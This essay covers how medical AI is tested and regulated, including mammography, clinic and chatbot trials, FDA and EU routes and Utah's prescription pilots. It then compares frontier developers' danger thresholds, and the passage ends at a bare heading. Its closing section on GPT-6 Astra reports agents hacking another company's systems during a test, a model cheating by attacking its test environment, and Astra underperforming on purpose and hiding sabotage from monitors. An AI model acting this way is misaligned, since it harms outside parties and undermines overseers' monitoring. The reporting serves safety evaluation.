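In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard service or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists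 detect cancers. Because MASAI compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, its result doesn't support letting the AI read mammograms alone.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20. AI-supported screening met this requirement but would have failed with a margin of 15%.

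AusDoc's headline overstates this evidence. Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be an increase of up to 18%, or about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which fits the 29% increase in detection that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes. Although screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might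 never have caused harm, so the higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it first appears. An earlier result from the same trial, a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, is a stronger reason to adopt the AI. A saving that large makes "not much worse" a reasonable standard, provided the margin is acceptable.

### Penda: better notes without clearly better recovery

At Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

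Clinicians at Penda had to request advice from the first version of the AI, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. A review of 100 of its outputs found none that were unsafe. When developing the second version, Penda considered having the AI check the notes as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda moved the check earlier. The developers also made the red alerts less strict, because early versions flagged so many gaps in patients' histories that clinicians might have started ignoring the alerts.

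*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the second version. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, some of the apparent reduction in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care.

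Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a stronger test, a randomised trial published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

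Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If failure was more common at clinics where more of the patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. The adjusted result is better evidence, but neither result shows a clear effect, so the AI would not have met a threshold that required better outcomes for patients.

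Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the written diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. No serious adverse event was attributed to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and had no prespecified test of safety.

### Why expert answers may not produce expert care

The four main studies here tested different combinations of people and AI.

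| Study | With AI | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | AI alone | Physicians, most of whom had AMIE's output | Diagnoses and plans |
| MASAI | One or two radiologists with AI | Two radiologists | Interval cancers |
| Penda trial | Clinical officers with AI | Clinical officers | Treatment failure |
| Oxford trial | Members of the public with AI | Members of the public using their usual methods | Choices in invented scenarios |

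*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the Oxford trial, which gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a web search. The researchers also tested the AI alone, which makes it possible to see where performance was lost.

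| | A relevant condition appeared in |
|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model |
| The model's chat with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

In 16 of 30 chats that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message to the model was incomplete, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those chats. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a chat included the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per chat on average, and only about a third were correct, so participants had to pick the right one without medical training.

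People without an AI model did better than those with one at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds, and about equally well at choosing what to do. Tests without people would not have predicted this. AI-simulated users named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, nearly twice the rate of the real participants they replaced.

The scenarios were invented, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better or try harder. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of the task also contributes to the failures researchers measure in consumer health AI. Newer models may also ask better questions than the three in the trial. The results therefore tell us little about how people would do with current models, but they are good evidence that a model's score alone can greatly overstate how much it helps people.

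Clinicians can also lose the benefit of good advice by not following it. In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. But clinicians should not accept all advice, because 42 pieces were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

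An invented example shows how rejecting correct AI advice and accepting wrong advice both affect the result. Suppose a clinician working alone is right on 75 of 100 cases and the AI on 90. The AI is right on 20 of the 25 cases the clinician gets wrong, and wrong on five that the clinician gets right. If the clinician accepts the AI's answer on ten of those 20 cases and three of those five, they are right on 75 + 10 − 3 = 82 cases. If they accept it on only four of the 20 and four of the five, they are right on 75, the same as without the AI.

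In studies that Bean and colleagues cite, AI alone was more accurate than clinicians with AI at reading chest X-rays and diagnosing cases. A developer who wants the AI to work without a clinician should still test it alone with patients, including on the questions, examinations and emergencies that a clinician would otherwise handle.

Randomised studies of medical AI don't always involve patients. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five written cases with or without GPT-4. Such a study can measure how AI changes physicians' decisions, but not what happens to patients afterwards.

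The care that follows a diagnosis can matter more than the diagnosis itself. In the Penda trial, 23 of the 132 patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure in the AI group started treatment (17%), compared with 36 of 153 in the other group (24%), a difference that was not significant. In both groups, most of these patients had not yet started treatment, so a more accurate AI could have increased the number of diagnoses with little effect on patients' health. A trial should therefore record whether patients received the test or treatment that the AI's advice called for.

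### Models that change before the trial ends

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The Oxford researchers collected their data in autumn 2024 and published in February 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to outperform GPT-4o, which they tested. Critics of trials can reasonably object that requiring them may keep patients waiting for evidence about a model that nobody would still choose.

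Part of the delay comes from waiting to measure the outcome rather than from randomisation. Counting interval cancers takes two years, but the Penda trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. Most of the time before its publication came after follow-up had ended. A regulator or hospital could see such results within months if researchers shared them before publication. However, short follow-up misses later benefits and harms.

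Smaller effects take longer to detect. The Penda trial needed about 9,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. Recruiting them at the same pace would take about a year, during which a developer might replace the model several times.

An adaptive trial can accommodate some of these changes. Researchers decide in advance how they may alter the trial as it runs, for example by adding a group for each new model and dropping models that do badly. A group without AI continues throughout. This avoids setting up a new trial for every model. Each model still needs enough patients, and researchers have to compare them with patients in the group without AI from the same period, because the mix of illnesses changes with the seasons.

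Another approach is to test a class of updates. The trial would evaluate a tool with a fixed task, interface and alert rules, and the gate would specify which model changes are allowed without a new trial. Penda designed AI Consult to allow such model swaps. Each new model would first need to pass tests on stored cases and a silent trial. But clinicians may respond differently to a new model. A more accurate model that produces twice as many red alerts, for example, may help less because clinicians stop reading them. The permitted class should therefore limit changes in alert rates as well as accuracy, and supervisors should watch the first live uses of each new model.

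Hospitals can also keep randomising after the trial. A small random share of clinics could stay on the previous version for a month after each update, so hospitals could compare the two versions under the same conditions. This would quickly reveal common problems, such as clinicians ignoring alerts, but not rare harms. Some clinics would also have to work without the AI occasionally, because comparing each version only with the last one can miss a gradual decline.

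The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the Oxford researchers work, argues that medical AI needs testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. Faster progress in AI doesn't remove that need. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99% of the Oxford scenarios when it worked alone, so more medical knowledge could hardly have improved that score. A newer model might still help people more by asking better questions and giving clearer advice, but researchers would have to test it with people to find out.

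## Authorising medical AI and watching it after release

In the United States and the European Union, software that diagnoses disease or guides its treatment is usually a medical device, and the manufacturer needs authorisation before selling it. Authorisation covers only the intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says the product is for. IDx-DR, for example, is authorised to look for diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes, but not to look for glaucoma or to examine children.

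The FDA has three main routes to market, and they generally demand more evidence as the risk rises.

| Route | Devices | What the manufacturer must show | Usual evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | Technical tests, often with a retrospective study on stored cases |
| De Novo | A new type with low to moderate risk | That general rules and requirements specific to the type can keep it safe and effective | Technical tests and often a clinical study |
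| Premarket approval | The highest-risk types | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from the device's own evidence | Usually a clinical trial |

IDx-DR took the De Novo route in 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any specialty. A De Novo decision creates a category, so later products can claim equivalence to the first. This saves repeated work, but each cleared product can become the comparator for the next, so performance can drift downward as it can in a chain of non-inferiority tests.

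Few manufacturers have run a trial like IDx-DR's. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 126 had only retrospective studies, so at most four had any prospective evidence. Those figures predate most current products, but 510(k) clearance still doesn't require a randomised trial. A hospital therefore can't assume that an authorised product has passed the later stages of testing, and should ask which of them it has passed.

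### Approving changes in advance

Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a device's future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, in which it lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. It can then release any change that stays within the plan and passes its tests, without a new application.

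A retinal system's plan might allow a new camera if the lower limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity stays above 80% in at least 300 new patients with the disease. Such a plan is a deployment gate, and to prevent drift it should require each version to be compared with all earlier ones, as Feng and colleagues recommend. Replacing the language model inside a medical adviser is harder to plan for, because the new model may behave differently in ways nobody anticipated.

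### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an organisation that a national authority has designated for the task) must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark and go on sale.

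European guidance doesn't fully specify which clinical evidence medical AI needs. In *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device*, Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues propose a score to fill that gap. A high-scoring device would need extensive clinical studies before approval, while a low-scoring one could go on sale sooner, with more of the evidence collected afterwards. Of the experts they consulted, 88% agreed that low-risk devices with a clear benefit could reach the market this way. The proposal depends on manufacturers collecting the later evidence, which a regulator could enforce by making the approval expire if they don't.

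The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and monitor the product after sale. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date may have changed. The device rules apply in the meantime.

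### One model behind three gates

The same underlying model could face strict rules, light ones or none, depending on how a company sells it.

| | Autonomous diagnostic | Software advising a clinician | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | IDx-DR | A tool that suggests diagnoses from a doctor's notes | Copilot Health |
| Who acts on the output | Clinic staff, with no specialist checking it | A clinician who can check it | The user |
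| US device gate | Authorisation | None if it meets four conditions | None if it offers only general information |

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work from ordinary medical information, address its recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the reasons for them. Because it analyses images, AI that helps a radiologist read mammograms is still a device, even though the radiologist decides. The last condition is an effective safeguard only if clinicians check advice well. In the Penda trial, experts judged most of the clinicians' decisions about red alerts unjustified, so a hospital should test how well its clinicians check advice even when the law doesn't require it to.

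Consumer chatbots can't use this exemption because they advise the public. They stay outside the device rules if they offer general information and their makers don't intend them to diagnose or treat anyone. Users can't easily tell general information from diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* reports that the company's consumer products handle tens of millions of health questions every day, and that people use Copilot to interpret symptoms and test results. Copilot Health, now in preview for some US subscribers, also draws on the user's medical records and wearable data.

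Microsoft AI cites a certified system for managing AI, external reviewers and advice from hundreds of clinicians as safeguards, but no device authorisation. The certification doesn't establish how often the answers are wrong, and neither do MAI-DxO's results against physicians, because MAI-DxO is a different system. If one answer in 100,000 were dangerous, ten million questions a day would produce 100 dangerous answers a day. Microsoft plans a more cautious release for a model it is developing with Mayo Clinic. Mayo will use the model in its own hospitals first and offer it elsewhere only after validation.

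### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions, although state law reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals. A state programme sets aside specific rules for a limited time so that companies can test products. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

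The system confirms the patient's identity, reads the label on the old prescription and checks it against a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug or change a dose. The original list of about 190 drugs excluded controlled substances but ranged from allergy tablets to blood thinners.

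The pilots relax physician review in stages. The table compares Doctronic's original terms with those of two later pilots, run by Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health, which prescribes acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe Nolla's terms.

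| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% each month |
| Agreement with physicians needed | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

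Doctronic's agreement lists several measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no error rate at which the review would end or resume. The state office must therefore use its own judgement to decide whether to loosen the review. Either side can end the pilot at any time, for any reason.

The original count was also too small for so many drugs, since 250 patients across 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Most of the evidence for letting the AI renew blood thinners could have come from renewals of allergy tablets. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it moves to the second phase. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

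The Utah Medical Board (2026), the state's medical licensing board, asked in April 2026 for the pilot to be suspended. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The pilot continued, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal and that the system would have to prove consistently safe before this changed.

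Results from the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

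The 91% is the better figure to compare with a deployment threshold. Getting a second opinion only on disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, which is also the flaw in rechecking only the answers an AI gets "wrong". Both figures are below the 98% that Legion has to exceed, although Legion's drugs are different and a request for more information is not necessarily a sign of danger. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it never asked about.

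Other early signs are mildly reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the company had rated the AI's disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the licensing board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

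Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to a human overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare quotes Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz as saying the company can tune the system to approve more. Such tuning would change the balance of errors the physicians had been reviewing, so it would be safer to restart the count of 250 afterwards.

Even a numerical pass mark leaves much uncertainty at these sample sizes. Legion can pass its first phase with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 4%. Under Nolla's rule about hard stops (conditions such as pregnancy that oblige the AI to hand the patient to a physician), the uncertainty depends on how many such patients appear. If 20 of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the AI catches them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such cases in the long run.

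In Utah's newer pilots in acne treatment and physical therapy, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's agreement has no such explicit trigger. Federal device law still applies to all these products, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in the prescription renewals, so in practice the state decides whether to allow them.

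### Retinal screening in routine use

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, has been on the market since 2018, so it better shows what happens after authorisation. Its manufacturer reports deployment in more than 1,000 clinics, but that figure is a poor guide to how many patients it examines. In *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI in the detection of diabetic eye disease*, Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023) followed four US health centres for a year. Their combined total rose from 89 examinations a month to 174, which is about two per centre per working day.

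Staff seem to have mattered more to adoption than accuracy did. Two of the centres rarely used the system until a clinician took charge of promoting it. Monthly examinations then rose from 8 to 95 at one centre and from 16 to 79 at the other. All the researchers worked for the manufacturer, and they chose four centres where adoption succeeded, so other clinics may do worse. Payment also affects adoption. In July 2026, Medicare's administrators proposed a new payment category for software, which would include retinal AI from 2027. Holland & Knight warn that paying for each use could increase use and spending without a clear link to patients' health.

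Accuracy has held up reasonably well outside trials. Hanhart and colleagues cite a national programme in Thailand in which retinal AI achieved 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity over 7,651 examinations, slightly below its performance in development. Image quality is a bigger problem. Without drops to widen the pupils, between 12% and 43% of patients had images that the AI couldn't grade, compared with 3.4% with drops. In IDx-DR's trial, only about 4% of participants had ungradable images. Clinics usually refer these patients to an eye doctor, so a clinic with 40% ungradable images refers many patients without screening them.

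False alarms add to the referrals. Where 10% to 15% of patients have the disease, only 12% to 51% of those flagged have it. Hanhart and colleagues also point out that studies of these systems mostly measure accuracy and efficiency, not whether patients keep their sight.

### What to track, and when to suspend

A clinic can track some quantities every week at almost no cost. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to investigate, though none measures accuracy directly.

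| Quantity | What a change might mean |
|---|---|
| Share of cases the AI can't process | A faulty camera, new staff or different patients |
| Share of patients flagged | Different patients, or a change in accuracy |
| How often clinicians override the AI | Worse advice, or less trust in it |
| Share of flagged patients who attend follow-up | A breakdown in referral |
| Complaints and serious incidents | Possible harm that needs investigation |

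Each quantity needs a breakdown by clinic, equipment, software version and patient group, because a fault at one site can disappear in the total.

The share of patients an AI flags is a poor guide to its sensitivity. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and the AI has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, close to the IDx-DR trial's results. It flags 16.8% of patients. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it flags 16.1%. If sensitivity stays at 87% but only 9% of patients have the disease, it flags 16.0%. Only an independent examination of the patients can distinguish a fall in sensitivity from a fall in the disease rate.

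To detect the fall from 87% to 80% with 90% power and a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, a clinic needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13) + 1.28 × √(0.80 × 0.20))² ÷ 0.07² ≈ 280

patients with the disease. At 10% prevalence, that means giving 2,800 screened patients a reference examination. The four US health centres together would take 16 months to screen that many, and during that time the less sensitive system would miss about 20 more patients than expected.

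Reviewing only a small sample makes this much harder. Of the 2,800 patients, the AI would wrongly clear about 36 at 87% sensitivity and 56 at 80%. A random check of 10% of the cleared patients would find about four of the 36 errors or six of the 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Utah's later phases have the same problem, since reviewing 5% to 10% of renewals can reveal common faults but probably not a modest rise in rare ones. Clinics can do better by pooling their data, or by reviewing more of the cases where an error would do most harm.

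Later outcomes could replace some of these examinations, but they are often missing. Patients whom the AI clears, usually the large majority, don't see a specialist, and a patient whose disease was missed may not notice any loss of sight for years. By then the patient may have changed clinics, and an eye doctor who finds advanced disease may not know that an AI had cleared the patient. Manufacturers have to report serious harm that their devices may have caused, but they can't report a missed diagnosis that nobody has connected to the device. A clinic can prepare for this by getting permission at the first screening to link the patient's result to later eye records.

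The threshold for suspension should depend on the consequences of a false alarm. Having specialists check every image again for a month is inexpensive and reversible, so the threshold can be low. In the same example, a clinic could bring specialists back if the AI misses 18 or more of the first 100 patients with the disease. A system that still has 87% sensitivity would reach that threshold about one time in ten, and one that has fallen to 80% would reach it nearly three times in four. Withdrawing the system should require stronger evidence, such as 49 or more misses among 280 patients with the disease, which an unchanged system would reach only about 2% of the time.

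These error rates apply to a single check. If a clinic tests new patients every month with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 26%, so the rule should set the risk for the whole year. Some events should lead to a pause without a statistical test, as in Utah's acne pilot. In retinal screening, a software fault that sends patients the wrong results could be one.

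The rule also has to cover how patients are examined while the system is off. A clinic with an ophthalmologist nearby can return to ordinary referrals. Elsewhere, patients might go unexamined, so it may be safer to keep taking the photographs and send them to specialists at another site.

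## How AI developers use expert ability in their danger thresholds

A medical regulator decides whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model usually writes the rules for deployment, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists twelve developers that have published such rules. The rules usually centre on a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to adding safeguards or halting. This section compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

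OpenAI's rule for biology, for example, starts from the threat of a person with basic technical training making a known biological weapon. It then defines the ability that would make this much more likely. A model reaches the High level if it gives such a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the level. They can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials by outside evaluators. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI needs safeguards such as trained refusals, monitoring and limits on access. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

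Developers can use expert ability in the wording of a danger threshold or in the pass marks of its tests. OpenAI's High threshold for biology mentions only novices. But according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company set the pass marks for three of its four High-level tests at the experts' 80th percentile and based the fourth on the experts' most common answers. OpenAI thinks that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so a model that solves laboratory problems as well as experts might supply what they are missing.

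| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Tracked level: helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| Biology, higher level | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 | Critical level: helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
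| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None | Critical level: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI |

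Developers use similar labels for different levels of danger. Google DeepMind's critical level for biology concerns people with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model.

### What the thresholds compare a model with

For its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise have required recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The comparison assumes a world with no AI better than that of 2023. The fixed date matters because a model compared with last year's model might always appear to add only a little.

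The thresholds for automated research are also based on human levels, and these have changed. In March 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Its current threshold is a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's threshold requires roughly equal cost. If a research staff costs $10 million a year and an AI could do the same work for $40 million, the AI would meet Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google DeepMind's.

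OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses human levels even more directly. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the first tier lacks abilities approaching those of expert humans, one in the second is broadly equivalent to an expert on complex, sustained tasks, and one in the third is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. The second and third tiers also require an ability to evade monitoring, so a model that matched experts but couldn't evade monitoring would not fit neatly into any tier. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory.

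Other thresholds describe the help a model gives to a person with a stated level of skill. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology are defined this way, as is the first half of OpenAI's Critical level, where the person is an expert. A model could be worse than every specialist and still cross CB-1 if it helped a science graduate past the steps where graduates usually fail. Comparing the model's score with experts' scores therefore can't show whether it has crossed one of these thresholds. An uplift trial, in which some people work with the model and others without it, provides direct evidence.

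A model can meet a threshold based on helping experts without meeting one based on replacing them. Suppose a model enables a leading virologist to build something that no virologist could build before, but is useless to anyone less skilled. It would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology but probably not CB-2, because the team would still have to recruit the virologist.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber depends on whether a model can break into many hardened systems by itself, regardless of what people can do. Some research thresholds also don't depend on human ability, because they measure the speed of AI progress. Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. In its example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power ninefold, so a doubled year would multiply it 81-fold. No test of a single model can show this doubling,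 and by the time the trend is visible, the models that caused it may have been in use for months.

### Astra and the Critical level for cyber

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave another reason for tightening controls during training, an earlier incident in which other OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI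 released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The most direct evidence for the Critical verdict came from Astra's attacks on two widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Astra also needed 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control of the operating system.

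OpenAI's other results were weaker evidence for this threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's code engine into working attacks. In one case, it failed with the flaw it was given, then used a different flaw from its training data. In a second test, which OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

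The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and two may not count as many. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge whether success against the browser and the operating system would carry over to other systems. It chose the cautious answer, although it could have relied on Irregular's result to avoid the Critical label. The label also publicizes the model's ability, so caution may not have been its only motive. A human baseline would not have helped with this decision, because the threshold doesn't depend on how long human specialists would need.

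Deciding that the safeguards were sufficient took more judgement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while Sol refused 59%. The company also gave models very hard tasks in simulated environments and deliberately left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The public version has further safeguards that check conversations and can block answers, and a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions.

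OpenAI gives approved defenders greater access to Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With that access, Astra completed 92% of requests to write an attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 2.4% under ordinary access. The judgement that Astra is safe to release therefore covers two quite different products, and the safety of the Daybreak Blue version depends heavily on how well OpenAI chooses the defenders.

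Other results count against the safeguards. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also acknowledges that the monitor in the public version may miss harmful actions or intervene too late. The company's framework calls for an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the full report on Astra's safeguards is internal. Outsiders can see that the safeguards are better than Sol's, but must partly trust OpenAI that they are good enough for a model this capable.

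It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. If a model reaches the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version does not include that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. The company held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra, restarted one on 28 August, and continued smaller work under stricter controls. This delayed development but did not halt it completely. A deployment gate requires a standard fixed in advance, and OpenAI did not have one if it settled the Critical standard while preparing a particular model for release.

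### Fable, CB-1 and CB-2

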